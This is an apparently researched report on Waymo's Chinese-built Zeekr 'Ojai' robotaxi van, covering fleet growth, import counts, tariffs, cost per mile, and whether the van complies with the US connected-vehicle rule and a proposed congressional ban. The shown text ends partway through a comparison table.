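Waymo's total fleet size doesn't show whether it has begun retiring Jaguars. Reports put the fleet at about 4,000 vehicles in May, September and October, which is consistent with each new Ojai replacing a Jaguar. But these figures are rounded, and adding 200 vans would increase the fleet by only 5%, which rounding could hide. Hubbard found that Waymo's California fleet kept growing through the disruptions of 2026, so at least in that state, Waymo seems to have added vehicles faster than it removed them.

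When Waymo opened the Ojai to everyone in August, it described the van as key to expanding its service to dozens of cities, according to ABC15. If Waymo reaches its target of 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, the Jaguars will make up a smaller share of the fleet even if it keeps them all. The 3,871 Jaguars in the June recall would make up 48% of a fleet of 8,000 and 19% of a fleet of 20,000.

### The Hyundai Ioniq 5

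Waymo also plans to put the sixth-generation Driver on the Hyundai Ioniq 5, an electric SUV that Hyundai builds in Georgia. Waymo would then be going back to adapting a car designed for ordinary drivers, and riders would lose the Ojai's wide sliding doors.

The Ioniq 5 project is well behind the Ojai. Waymo began testing the new Driver on the Ioniq 5 in July 2026 with a specialist on board. The car was still in testing on 1 September, according to Axios, and in October Herger noted that people had spotted very few Ioniq 5s.

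The Ojai's timetable gives a rough idea of how long the Ioniq 5's remaining steps could take. Waymo began running the van with nobody at the wheel in February 2026, offered the first public rides about four months later, and opened it to all riders in three cities six months after the driverless start. If Waymo had taken the specialists out of the Ioniq 5 in December 2026 and moved at the same speed, all riders in its first cities could have used the car in June 2027. Waymo might go faster, because the driving system is no longer new. But California would have to authorise another model, and it took much longer to approve the Ojai than Waymo's earlier updates.

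Waymo will need the Hyundai Ioniq 5, or many more Zeekr vans, to meet its 2027 target. Analysts expect it to have imported about 5,000 Zeekr vans by the end of 2026. Together with 3,871 Jaguars, that would make about 8,900 vehicles, so Waymo would have to add more than 11,000 in a year. Hyundai plans to make "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for Waymo, according to Stumpf, which would be enough if they arrived in time.

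The Hyundai Ioniq 5 also gives Waymo a possible fallback. Axios suggested that if the US blocked Chinese-built vehicles, Waymo could send future Zeekr vans to its overseas markets and rely on the Hyundai in the US. The Ojai could then be a fairly brief successor to the Jaguar in America. The Hyundai isn't yet carrying public passengers, so it can't fill that role for now.

### Can Waymo keep 20,000 robotaxis busy?

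The 20,000-vehicle target comes from *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026), which reported on 19 October that Waymo had 4,000 vehicles and would pay for the expansion partly with $5 billion it had just borrowed. The plan also called for 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters summary, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026). The original report relied on unnamed people familiar with the plans, and Waymo did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it.

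The figure for 2026 fits Waymo's earlier goal of a million rides a week by the end of the year. Waymo averaged about 125 rides a week per vehicle in May, and at that rate 8,000 vehicles would provide about a million.

Waymo would find it very hard to grow from 4,000 vehicles on 19 October to 8,000 by 31 December. It would have to add about 380 a week, more than twenty times the rate at which it added Ojais over the summer. It probably has enough money, since $5 billion spread over 16,000 extra vehicles is about $310,000 each, well above estimates of what an Ojai costs to build. It was also importing vans much faster than it was putting them into service. The limits are therefore more likely to be how quickly it can prepare the vans, look after them and find passengers for them.

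#### Demand

California publishes detailed figures, which give mixed evidence about demand. Waymo completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, up 50% from September 2025. But July and August were weak, and Hubbard calculated that rides over the whole quarter fell 3% from the previous quarter.

Over the same period, the distance Waymo's vehicles drove in the state rose by 18%. The share of miles with no rider on board rose from 41.1% to 47.9%, so about 85% of the additional miles were empty. Some empty driving is unavoidable because a robotaxi has to reach its next passenger and return to a depot, but miles driven with no ride assigned rose by 50%.

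Hubbard offers three possible explanations: Waymo may have added vehicles before there were enough riders for them, it may have been preparing new territory, or its cars may have been badly distributed while its freeway service was only partly restored. The first would be a problem for a company about to buy thousands more vehicles, while the other two should be temporary. The data don't show which explanations are right. One quarter is also a short time, and it ended about four weeks after Waymo opened service in San Diego, so riders there had little time to start using it.

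Waymo's vehicles outside California are probably less busy than those in the state. If Waymo was giving a little over 500,000 rides a week nationwide in September, California accounted for about 70% of them with just over half of the fleet. Ridership usually takes time to grow in newer markets, but Waymo has been sending many of its new vans there.

#### Charging, depots and staff

Electric car owners in San Diego complained that large numbers of robotaxis were using public fast chargers and making other drivers queue, according to *Waymo fleet crowds San Diego chargers, straining EV access* (Hsu, 2026). Local politicians responded by calling for tighter oversight of driverless vehicles.

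A few dozen vans can cause queues if they charge at the same time. Suppose 50 vans each charge twice a day for 36 minutes. Three chargers running around the clock could in theory provide those 60 hours of charging, but if half the vans charge at once when demand drops after the morning rush, they need 25 chargers. Waymo could avoid queues by building enough chargers at its own depots, or by sending vans to public ones only at night.

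Depots also take up a lot of space. The San Francisco site held about 200 vehicles when Herger counted them, so parking 16,000 more at once would take about 80 sites of that size. Waymo could manage with fewer, since many vehicles are on the road at any time, but it would still need land, power and workers in every city. Stumpf points out that people have to vacuum the cars and plug them in.

Waymo's remote staff also have more to do as the fleet drives farther. They helped vehicles in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about 1,760 times a day. The rate was 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same as in the previous quarter. Vehicles also need help when they are empty. Unless that rate falls, requests will increase fivefold if mileage does.

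#### Territory and permits

In California, Waymo has permission to serve far more places than it does. Its latest filing lists 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 in five, but it is opening them gradually. Waymo can act quickly once it has permission, as it did in San Diego. *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) reported on 21 August that Waymo had final approval there, and public rides began eleven days later.

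A larger territory needs more vehicles, or riders will wait longer. In late October Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In San Diego it extended the service north to La Jolla. The areas in Bloomberg's September list add up to about 1,590 square miles, so this was an increase of about 16%. Waymo would need about 600 more vehicles to keep the same number per square mile. San Diego already had few vehicles for its area, at most about one van per square mile, compared with more than seven in Los Angeles.

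Restrictions on where the cars can drive may also reduce demand. After California's November order, Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide, Dnistran reported. Its previous freeway pause lasted from May until late July. Hubbard estimated that weekly rides in California averaged 288,000 in July and August, 9% below June, then jumped in September as freeway access returned. Summer holidays may explain part of the dip. But freeways matter most for long trips, such as airport rides, and without them an Ojai may be too slow to compete with a human driver.

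## Where is the Ojai made, and what does it cost?

Zeekr builds the Ojai in China to a Swedish design, and Waymo turns it into a robotaxi in Arizona. Most outside estimates put the cost of a finished van between $98,000 and $125,000, compared with about $200,000 for a converted Jaguar. Waymo has not confirmed any of these totals. If they are roughly right, Waymo pays more in US tariffs on each van than it pays Zeekr for it.

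### From Gothenburg to Mesa

Engineers developed the Ojai at CEVT, a Geely centre in Gothenburg that later became part of Zeekr's European development organisation, according to Newmobility.news' *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco* (2026). Zeekr builds the vans in Ningbo, a port on China's east coast. Customs and industry records list them under the code name CM1e, CleanTechnica reported.

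The van that Zeekr ships includes the bodywork, battery and cabin, as Electrek pointed out. News reports often call it a "chassis" or "skateboard", which wrongly suggests only a flat frame with a battery and wheels. It arrives without the sensors, driving computers and communication equipment, which Waymo adds itself, partly to comply with the US connected-vehicle rule.

The vans arrive by ship at the Port of Los Angeles and continue overland to Mesa, a city just east of Phoenix. Waymo runs a plant there with Magna, a Canadian company that makes car parts and assembles vehicles for other brands. The plant covers 239,000 square feet (about 22,000 square metres), according to Electric Drives' *Waymo scales up its autonomous EV fleet with Zeekr and Jaguar*. Waymo designs and builds the core components of the vans' lidar in California.

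Waymo also works with carmakers so that base vehicles arrive "Waymo Driver ready", which presumably means the mounts and wiring are already in place and workers don't have to take a finished car apart. A new vehicle could start picking up passengers as soon as 30 minutes after leaving the factory, according to *The First Mass-Produced Robotaxi Is Here*. Only the Phoenix area can benefit from that, because vans for other cities still have to travel a long way.

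The Ojai's vehicle engineering was done in Sweden, its heavy manufacturing is done in China, and its driving system is developed and installed in the United States. Neither Waymo nor Zeekr appears to have published the number of jobs that the Ojai supports in any of the three countries.

### How many vans has Waymo imported?

The best count comes from ImportGenius, a trade-data company that examined ships' cargo records for Forbes. It found that Zeekr had shipped more than 3,200 of the vans to Los Angeles between 2024 and early August 2026, including more than 2,600 in 2026.

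Waymo has not confirmed the total, and the customs records do not name it as the recipient, but Newmobility.news noted that Zeekr has no other known American customer for this model. The true number could be higher than 3,200 because ImportGenius counted only documents that identified Zeekr or the vehicle.

MoffettNathanson, a research firm that tracks shipping data, estimated that Waymo would import 5,000 Zeekr vehicles by the end of 2026, according to Axios, which cited TechCrunch. In October, Herger gave a planned total of 5,100, citing the New York Post.

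Both numbers are plausible. Zeekr shipped about 370 vans a month in the first seven months of the year and needed to ship only about 360 a month from August to December to reach 5,000. But that estimate counts vans arriving at a port, and many of those were still a long way from carrying passengers.

In mid-August Waymo had about 300 Ojais in commercial service. Electrek reported nearly 1,000 more at the factory in Mesa, Arizona, hundreds of them already converted. AutoTechInsight reported just over 500 there that month, perhaps because its count was from a different day or covered only part of the site. Even with the higher figure, these counts leave out about 1,900 of the imported vans. Some of those were test vehicles or were waiting in cities where service had not yet opened, and others may have been in storage.

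Waymo could not yet charge for Ojai rides in California, so it had a good reason not to hurry. A stockpile of Ojais would also be useful if the US government blocked further imports.

### How far is Mesa from tens of thousands a year?

Waymo has not published the plant's output. The best guide to it is the growth of the Jaguar fleet, which was roughly 180 cars a month, or 2,200 a year, between May 2025 and the recall of June 2026.

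To make 20,000 vehicles a year, the low end of "tens of thousands", the Mesa plant would have to finish about 1,670 a month. That is nine times the Jaguar rate and four and a half times the rate at which Zeekr vans were arriving, so Mesa could not reach 20,000 in 2026 even if it converted every van on the day it arrived. It would need faster shipments from China, a large supply of Hyundais, or both.

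Waymo has described the target as a capacity, meaning what the plant could produce with enough vehicles and workers. *Scaling our fleet through US manufacturing* (2025) describes Waymo's plan for an automated assembly line so that Mesa could handle several models at higher volumes. In February 2026, Waymo was "beginning to meaningfully scale" towards the target, and in May it was still working towards it.

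The sixth-generation Driver has 17 fewer sensors than the Jaguar's system, so it should be quicker to install. The Mesa factory may therefore equip vehicles considerably faster without expanding, but Waymo has not said how long each van takes.

### How the tariffs add up

The US charges several duties on a Chinese electric car, each a percentage of the value the importer declares, so the rates can be added.

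In early 2024 the total US duty on Chinese electric cars was 27.5%. This combined the ordinary 2.5% duty on cars with a 25% penalty duty on Chinese goods from Donald Trump's first term, according to *Excluding Mexican Chinese EVs From US* (2024), a working paper from the Baker Institute. In May, Fortune (2024) reported that the Biden administration was about to quadruple the tax on Chinese electric cars. The penalty duty rose to 100% in September, which made the total 102.5%.

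Most recent reports put the tariff at 127.5%. Anderson (2026), in *Google's Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet*, took that rate from Forbes and did not break it down. The extra 25 points are almost certainly the 25% duty on imported cars that Trump introduced in April 2025.

| Duty | Rate | Cost on a $38,000 van |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary duty on cars | 2.5% | $950 |
| Penalty duty on Chinese electric cars | 100% | $38,000 |
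| Duty on imported cars since April 2025 (probable) | 25% | $9,500 |
| Total | 127.5% | $48,450 |

The rate is somewhat uncertain. AutoTechInsight also cited Forbes but gave 102.5%, as did CleanTechnica. Forbes may have revised its article. The higher rate better fits the duties now in force, because 102.5% leaves out the 2025 duty.

When Waymo and Geely announced their partnership in 2021, the duty on a $38,000 van would have been $10,450. By the time Zeekr was shipping in volume, it was $48,450. Waymo had by then spent years on the van and designed its new hardware around it, so switching to another vehicle might have cost more than paying the duty. The duty on 5,000 vans comes to about $242 million, or about 5% of the $5 billion Waymo borrowed in October.

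Installing the driving equipment in Arizona reduces the import duty. If Zeekr installed $25,000 worth of equipment in Ningbo, that would raise the van's declared value and could add nearly $32,000 in duty. Waymo may still owe duty on parts it imports separately, but probably at much lower rates.

### What one finished van costs

The lowest of the common estimates is $98,000 per vehicle, made up of $38,000 for the base van, $40,000 in tariffs, and $20,000 for driving equipment. Axios credited these figures to the technology site TechTimes.

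The $38,000 is the best-supported part. Anderson reported that US import declarations, as described by Forbes, value the van at around that amount, and The Next Web had already given the same price in May. It is also close to the roughly $40,000 that the related Zeekr Mix costs in China, which is slightly odd because a company buying thousands of vans would normally pay less than retail. But Waymo's van is custom-made and has expensive doors, which could cancel out the discount.

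The $78,000 figure is probably too low. CleanTechnica's version of the calculation applies a 102.5% tariff to a price of $38,000 to $38,500, which gives almost exactly $78,000 at the higher price. With a 127.5% tariff, a $38,000 van costs about $86,500 after duty. Adding the same $20,000 of equipment brings the total to $106,500, up from $98,000.

The equipment cost is the least certain. Electrek reported that Waymo has estimated its hardware cost at under $20,000 per vehicle, while Forbes estimated about $25,000. CleanTechnica called the Forbes figure rough and noted that it excludes installation.

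Morgan Stanley's estimate is very different, at about $125,000 for the whole vehicle. Sherwood News' *What Google's new Waymo van means for Tesla* broke this down into $38,000 for the van and $85,000 for the driverless upgrades. These add up to nearly the full estimate, so it has no separate amount for the tariff. The bank may have included the tariff in the $85,000, in which case its estimate is close to the others once installation is added. If it left the tariff out, the true total would be more than $170,000.

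| Estimate | Base van after duty | Driving equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechTimes, via Axios | $78,000 | $20,000 | $98,000 |
| Same estimate with a 127.5% tariff | $86,500 | $20,000 | $106,500 |
| Forbes, via Anderson | $86,500 | $25,000 | $111,500 |
| Morgan Stanley, as reported | $38,000 (no duty shown) | $85,000 | about $125,000 |
| Morgan Stanley, if duty is extra | $86,500 | $85,000 | $171,500 |

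The Forbes figure is the most reasonable to use because it is based on the declared price and the full tariff. It is probably still somewhat low, since workers also have to install and test the equipment. In October, Herger gave a range of $98,000 to $115,000, which covers most of these possibilities but not the higher reading of Morgan Stanley's estimate.

### Is it really half the price of a Jaguar?

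A Jaguar I-Pace costs around $75,000, and fitting the fifth-generation Driver adds $120,000 to $130,000, according to Sherwood News, which gives the usual total of about $200,000. *The First Mass-Produced Robotaxi Is Here* put the total at around $150,000 but acknowledged that some estimates were higher. Electrek expected an Ojai to cost less than half as much as a Jaguar. The $98,000 estimate is just under half of $200,000, but the Forbes total is about 56% of it.

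Electrek also saw the Ojai as a striking sign of China's lead in making electric cars cheaply. The Zeekr costs about half as much as the Jaguar before the tariff but about $11,500 more after it, so any saving has to come from the driving equipment.

Waymo attributes the lower cost to fewer cameras, its own chips, and cheaper lidar and radar, whose prices have fallen across the industry, partly because carmakers now put lidar in ordinary cars. These savings don't depend on Zeekr, so the same equipment should be about as cheap on a Hyundai built in Georgia, and Waymo would pay no import duty on the finished car.

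The saving is hard to estimate because the published figures cover different costs. The $25,000 for the Ojai seems to be mostly parts, while the $120,000 or more for the Jaguar is the cost of producing the whole conversion. Morgan Stanley's $85,000 may be a fairer comparison, but if the duty comes on top of that, an Ojai saves Waymo only about $28,500. With the Forbes figures, it saves $88,500.

### The vehicle's cost per mile

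A robotaxi's purchase price matters less than how many miles it lasts. The vehicle's cost per mile is its price divided by its lifetime mileage.

An Ojai that costs $111,500 and lasts 300,000 miles would cost 37 cents a mile, assuming no resale value and no interest on the purchase. Waymo has not published a design life for the van, but InsideEVs reported in January that Waymo's Jaguars still had "hundreds of thousands of miles" left before retirement. At the 63,000 miles a year that Waymo's cars appear to average in California, an Ojai would reach 300,000 miles in just under five years.

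Waymo earns money only when a rider is on board, which was the case for 52.1% of the miles its California cars drove in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, 37 cents per mile driven works out to 71 cents per mile with a rider.

| Case | Vehicle cost | Lifetime miles | Cost per mile | Cost per mile with a rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ojai, 127.5% tariff | $111,500 | 300,000 | $0.37 | $0.71 |
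| Ojai, 27.5% tariff, as in early 2024 | $73,500 | 300,000 | $0.24 | $0.47 |
| Ojai, no tariff | $63,000 | 300,000 | $0.21 | $0.40 |
| Ojai that wears out early | $111,500 | 150,000 | $0.74 | $1.43 |
| Ojai, higher Morgan Stanley reading | $171,500 | 300,000 | $0.57 | $1.10 |
| Jaguar, usual estimate | $200,000 | 300,000 | $0.67 | $1.28 |
| Jaguar, lower estimate | $150,000 | 300,000 | $0.50 | $0.96 |

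Waymo's cars in California drove about eight miles per ride that quarter, including miles without passengers. At that distance, the vehicle itself costs about $3 a ride for an Ojai and $5.40 for a $200,000 Jaguar.

Durability affects the cost per mile more than tariffs do. Abolishing every duty would save 16 cents a mile, while halving the van's lifespan would add 37 cents. An Ojai has to last about 167,000 miles to match the cost per mile of a $200,000 Jaguar that lasts 300,000 miles, and about 223,000 miles if the Jaguar costs $150,000.

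Nobody outside Waymo can yet tell whether it will. An Ojai that started driverless work in February 2026 and drove 63,000 miles a year would have covered only about 50,000 miles by early December. Some of the test vans are older, but Waymo has not released their mileage or repair records. The powered doors are an obvious part to watch because they open and close on every ride, and the Jaguar has no equivalent.

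### What the estimates leave out

These figures cover buying the vehicle, but not charging, cleaning, repairs, tyres, insurance, depots, remote staff or the years of research behind the Driver.

Waymo doesn't publish these costs for each vehicle, but a few assumptions give a rough idea of them. A van driven 63,000 miles a year covers about 170 miles a day, so one $15 cleaning a day would cost about 9 cents a mile. Electricity would add 7.5 cents a mile if the van used 0.3 kilowatt-hours a mile at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. Remote help at California's rate of 4.9 times per 1,000 miles would add another 1.5 cents a mile if it cost $3 each time.

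Those three items come to 18 cents a mile, about half the cost of the van. Insurance and depot space could easily cost more, since every $10,000 a year spent on a van adds 16 cents a mile. Waymo pays most of these bills whichever vehicle it sends, so even if the Ojai costs half as much as a Jaguar, a ride in it will cost more than half as much to provide.

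## Does a vehicle built in China comply with the US connected-vehicle rule?

The Ojai probably complies, provided that Zeekr ships it without communication equipment or driving software, as Waymo says it does. The connected-vehicle rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025, bans Chinese-linked communication and driving technology and bars companies under Chinese control from selling connected cars. It does not ban a car just because it was built in China. The department does not appear to have published a ruling on the Ojai, so the answer depends on the wording of the rule and on Waymo's account of what the van contains when it arrives.

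### The risk behind the rule

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained its reasons in *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). It feared that connected cars could send sensitive data to China, and that someone there could take control of them remotely. Chinese law can compel companies to cooperate with the security and intelligence services, so a carmaker might have to spy on its customers even if it didn't want to.

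The bureau thought a foreign government could use data from cars to map American infrastructure or follow police and military fleets. It also warned that many cars failing at once could block major roads. A mild, accidental version of this happened in December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco's streets during the power failures.

One commenter on the draft called these threats hypothetical and argued that Chinese firms have good reason not to provoke a conflict. The bureau accepted that many of the risks lay in the future but wanted to act before anyone exploited them. The rule is about what companies could be forced to do, so a clean record doesn't exempt a carmaker.

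### What the rule bans, and when

Whether the Ojai complies depends mostly on the rule's definitions, which appear in *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), part of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

A connected vehicle is a road vehicle that has a maximum loaded weight of 10,000 pounds or less and communicates wirelessly with any other network or device. A Bluetooth link to a phone is enough, so almost every new car qualifies.

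Communication equipment means the hardware and software that directly enable radio communication above 450 megahertz, such as cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth modules. The definition excludes equipment used only for sensing, such as lidar and radar, and equipment that only receives signals, such as GPS and FM radio.

The rule restricts driving software, meaning the software but not the sensors in a system that can do all the driving, even if only in certain places. Such systems include the Waymo Driver but not ordinary driver assistance.

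The restricted communication and driving software is the code that runs on a system's main processors. The rule exempts firmware (the low-level code that controls a single device), most open-source software, and code from before 17 March 2026 that no Chinese-linked company has maintained since. But according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited FAQs on the Connected Vehicles Rule*, the bureau later said that old code counts as new if a foreign company supplies it after that date. Waymo therefore could not use the exemption for older code to accept old Zeekr communication software in newly delivered vans.

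Technology counts as linked to China if a Chinese-linked company designed, developed, manufactured or supplied it. That includes any company based in China and any company elsewhere that Chinese owners control. The bureau refused to set a minimum shareholding. In one of its examples, a 1% government stake is enough because it comes with a board seat and a veto. Zeekr, as part of a Chinese carmaker, is clearly covered. An engineer's Chinese citizenship does not by itself link an American employer's technology to China.

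| What the rule bans | First model year | Effect on the Ojai |
|---|---|---|
| Importing or selling finished connected vehicles with Chinese-linked communication or driving software | 2027 | None, if all of that software comes from Waymo or other permitted suppliers |
| Chinese-controlled manufacturers selling connected vehicles or running robotaxi services with them | 2027 | None, because Alphabet controls Waymo |
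| Importing Chinese-linked communication hardware | 2030 (or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year) | None, if Zeekr installs no such hardware and Waymo buys its own elsewhere |

The rule covers imports and sales of new vehicles, so it does not require existing ones to be taken off the road. Waymo does not appear to have said what model year its Ojais are. Any that count as 2026 models are exempt from the first two bans, whatever software they contain.

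### From Ningbo to Arizona

#### Who is the manufacturer?

Zeekr builds the van, but Waymo counts as a connected-vehicle manufacturer under the rule because it installs the Driver in Arizona. The rule defines such a manufacturer as a US person or company that makes finished connected vehicles in the United States, imports them for sale or adds driving software to them.

In one of the bureau's examples, a Chinese-controlled company buys cars from an American company, adds its own driving system and starts a robotaxi service. The bureau treats the company that added the system as the manufacturer and bars it from running the service without permission. By the same reasoning, Waymo, which adds its own driving system to a vehicle built in China, is the manufacturer of the finished Ojai.

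That helps Waymo, because it is American, but also makes it responsible for complying. Some commenters on the draft wanted an exemption for businesses that hire another company to build vehicles for their own use, but the bureau refused. Waymo could still argue that it never "sells" an Ojai, since it keeps the vans and sells only rides. But the rule's definition of a sale includes supplying vehicles for "commercial operations", and the bureau said the answer would depend on the contract. Waymo has a stronger case if it keeps Chinese-linked software out of the van.

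#### Is the van "connected" at the port?

A van that cannot communicate wirelessly is not a connected vehicle, so the ban on importing finished connected vehicles doesn't apply to it.

Waymo could also argue that the van isn't finished, because the rule counts installing a driving system as manufacturing. This argument is weaker because the base vehicle has a steering wheel and the bureau refers to companies adding driving systems to "otherwise completed" cars.

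The first argument depends on Zeekr leaving out every radio that can both send and receive. If a Bluetooth module stayed in the dashboard, the van could count as connected when it arrived, and Zeekr's software for that module could make the import illegal from model year 2027. A GPS receiver would not cause this problem. Zeekr can omit these parts because it builds the van for Waymo alone.

It also matters little who imports the van. Even a Geely company could import it if the van was not connected.

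#### What changes in Arizona?

Once Waymo installs its modems, computers and software, the Ojai is a finished connected vehicle. Waymo must then be able to show the origin of everything in it that handles communication or driving.

If a Chinese company wrote even one component of a driving system's software, the bureau treats the whole software suite as Chinese-linked. It rejected setting a minimum percentage of Chinese code because companies could add harmless code to get below it. From model year 2030, Waymo will also have to check the chips in its communication hardware. A control unit assembled outside China would break the rule if it contained a microcontroller made in China. The same duties would apply to Waymo's Hyundais.

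Waymo may not have to certify the Ojai's software. Manufacturers normally certify their software to the bureau at least 60 days before the first sale of each model year, unless no foreign company has an interest in it, such as a licence or a maintenance contract. Foreigners owning some Alphabet shares would not normally count as such an interest. If Waymo owns all the relevant code, it could therefore comply without the department reviewing the Ojai. The main deterrent is the penalty for a wilful violation, which can reach $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

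### How Waymo has made its case

Waymo took this position before the rule was final. In comments to the department in 2024, it argued that its vehicles should be outside the rule because American companies owned and installed all the connected technology. It said Geely supplied "base vehicles" without telematics, the equipment a car uses to exchange data with its maker. A WIRED article reproduced in aiglobaltech's *Waymo finds way around US restrictions* (2025) describes the comments.

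Waymo also said it supported the rule. When the department published the final rule, spokesperson Ethan Teicher told The Verge that the company was still reviewing it (*US finalizes rule to effectively ban Chinese vehicles, which could include Polestar*). Teicher told WIRED the same month that Waymo did not expect the rule to affect its use of the Zeekr vehicle.

Waymo's argument has hardly changed since. In May 2026, Gadget Review's *Meet Ojai, Waymo’s New Chinese-Made Robotaxi* reported Waymo's position that only "non-connected base vehicles" enter the country, and Waymo told Axios much the same in September. Waymo deserves credit for being consistent, but every version relies on its own description of the van.

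### The case against it

Senator Bernie Moreno challenged Waymo at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 4 February 2026. Waymo's Mauricio Peña had just told the committee that the United States was in a race with Chinese companies over autonomous vehicles, Carscoops reported. Moreno made the "getting in bed with China" remark and also accused Waymo of bypassing the connected-vehicle rule, according to SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). He said it was "completely ridiculous" to suggest that giving a Chinese company a market for its cars would create American jobs.

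Peña said that the vans arrive with no connectivity and argued that a stable supply of vehicles helps Waymo expand faster, according to Medill on the Hill's *Tesla, Waymo execs testify in Senate's self-driving vehicles debate* (2026).

If Peña's account is accurate, the lack of connectivity rebuts the legal charge. The need for a stable supply doesn't fully answer Moreno's economic complaint, because Waymo can grow faster and still give valuable business to a Chinese carmaker, but the rule doesn't forbid that. In April, Moreno co-sponsored a bill that would ban connected vehicles made in China, even those with American software. This suggests that he also saw a gap in the existing rule.

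A stronger legal objection comes from the bureau's own commentary, though it fails on the facts Waymo has given. The bureau wrote that the rule would prohibit the sale of finished connected vehicles made by a Chinese-controlled company, even if that company was working for an American one. Read alone, that seems to cover the Ojai. But the bureau explained that the Chinese company "supplies" the restricted technology by installing it, and the contract manufacturer in its example installs both the communication hardware and the software. Waymo says Zeekr installs neither.

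The van's brakes and steering have to accept commands from Waymo's computers, and Zeekr may have written some of the code that lets them. If that code runs on a small controller inside the brakes, it is probably exempt firmware, but if it runs on one of the driving system's main processors, the department could reasonably ask whether it is part of the driving software. Waymo does not appear to have published enough detail to show which is the case.

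### Has the department decided?

No ruling has been published, but Waymo may have received one privately. A company that wants to do something the rule forbids can apply for a specific authorization, and the department does not publish those decisions. A company unsure whether the rule applies can ask for an advisory opinion, which the department may publish. An advisory opinion would suit Waymo better, since Waymo maintains that it is doing nothing forbidden. The department could also notify Waymo that it needs a specific authorization.

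The department has granted some broader exemptions, but they would not cover a commercial fleet of otherwise prohibited vans. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Ban on Connected Vehicles Narrowed with General Authorizations* lists three, which cover vehicles for limited uses such as testing or for temporary import, products headed for export, and technology from suppliers on an approved list that the department had yet to publish. The testing exemption might have covered Waymo's early prototypes, but not vans that carry paying passengers.

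### Why Volvo needed permission

Geely or its founder, Li Shufu, controls the Swedish car brands Volvo and Polestar. Volvo received a specific authorization in May 2026. Polestar said it would stop selling cars in the United States from model year 2027.

From model year 2027, a Chinese-controlled manufacturer may not sell a connected car in the United States without permission, even if it builds the car there and buys all the communication equipment from American suppliers. Volvo and Polestar are under Chinese control, so they are not exempt, even though Volvo's South Carolina factory has built cars for both brands. Waymo has American owners, so it can comply by controlling what goes into the van.

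Oddly, this means a Volvo built in South Carolina needs permission, while an Ojai built in Ningbo may not. The bureau argues that a manufacturer has privileged access to all of a car's systems before selling it. Volvo has that access to its cars' modems and software, but Waymo installs those parts in the Ojai after the van leaves Zeekr. The argument is reasonable for communication and driving systems but less convincing for the rest of the van, which Zeekr controls throughout production.

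Volvo's permission is a weak precedent for Waymo. The department decides each application separately, looking at how well the company can keep the Chinese government away from its technology. It can require outside audits and withdraw an authorization at any time. Since it does not publish its decisions, outsiders can't tell what Volvo promised or whether Polestar could have obtained the same terms.

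Volvo has the advantage of the department's explicit approval. As far as the public knows, Waymo has only its own reading of the rule.

### Which security risks remain?

Leaving out Zeekr's communication equipment deals with the most direct risks. Without its own modem on board, Zeekr has no direct connection through which to track the van, download its data or send it commands. This also makes it much harder to attack thousands of vans at once.

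The bureau used similar reasoning when it left battery controllers out of the rule. These controllers normally have no wireless link, so they would have to communicate through equipment that the rule already restricts. In the Ojai, that equipment belongs to Waymo. The protection depends on whether Waymo stops the van's Chinese-made parts from using Waymo's connection, for example by blocking all messages except the few the Driver needs.

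Firmware is the largest remaining gap. The brakes, steering, battery and powered doors all need it, and the bureau admitted that firmware carries security risks similar to those of the software it restricted. The bureau exempted firmware because suppliers usually deliver it inside the hardware, so banning it would in effect have banned Chinese car parts. Someone could program hostile code in a brake controller to act on a certain date or at a certain mileage, without needing a radio. No one has reported finding such code in an Ojai, but it would be harder to rule out than a hidden modem, which inspectors could look for by taking a van apart or listening for the modem's signals.

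Repairs and updates could also introduce harmful code. If Zeekr supplies new firmware for its parts, Waymo could unknowingly deliver a harmful update through its own secure network. Waymo could reduce this danger by testing each update on a few isolated vans first, but a test might miss code designed to stay inactive for months.

The bureau recognised a security risk in Chinese lidar but left such lidar out of the rule, so carmakers may still use it. The issue matters less for the Ojai than for many other cars because the Ojai's lidar is Waymo's own.

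Waymo has therefore removed the easiest ways for a Chinese company to spy on the van or interfere with it. The remaining risk is mostly sabotage planted in advance, which would be harder to carry out and would probably end Geely's business with Waymo if discovered. The connected-vehicle rule does not require Waymo to show how it guards against such sabotage.

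## Would Congress's proposed ban stop the Ojai?

The Connected Vehicle Security Act would probably stop Waymo from importing more Ojais. If it becomes law in roughly its current form, the ban will start on 1 January 2027, unless the Commerce Department grants an exception. The vans already carrying passengers could probably stay on the road. As of 5 December 2026, neither chamber of Congress had passed the bill, but the House was due to consider it the following week.

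### What the bill adds to the existing rule

The existing connected-vehicle rule restricts Chinese technology and Chinese-controlled manufacturers, so Waymo can use a van built in China if its electronics come from elsewhere. The bill would also restrict the van itself.

Senators Bernie Moreno and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the first version on 29 April. The *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would ban importing, making or selling connected vehicles from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, whatever software they run. The ban would still apply if someone removed the restricted electronics before import or installed them afterwards. A vehicle would also count as connected if its maker designed it to communicate, even if it couldn't do so when it reached the port.

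Those provisions would defeat Waymo's argument that only "non-connected base vehicles" enter the country. Moving the factory out of China wouldn't avoid the ban either, because the April text also treats a vehicle as Chinese if China has jurisdiction over the company that makes or supplies it. The text separately bans vehicles from manufacturers that are more than 15% Chinese-owned.

The bill also covers more parts than the existing rule. Akin Gump's *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime* lists airbags, seatbelts and some battery electronics among the additions.

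The sponsors in both chambers have since agreed on a newer version, based on a House text dated 1 December.

| | Existing rule | Senate text, April 2026 | House text, December 2026, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
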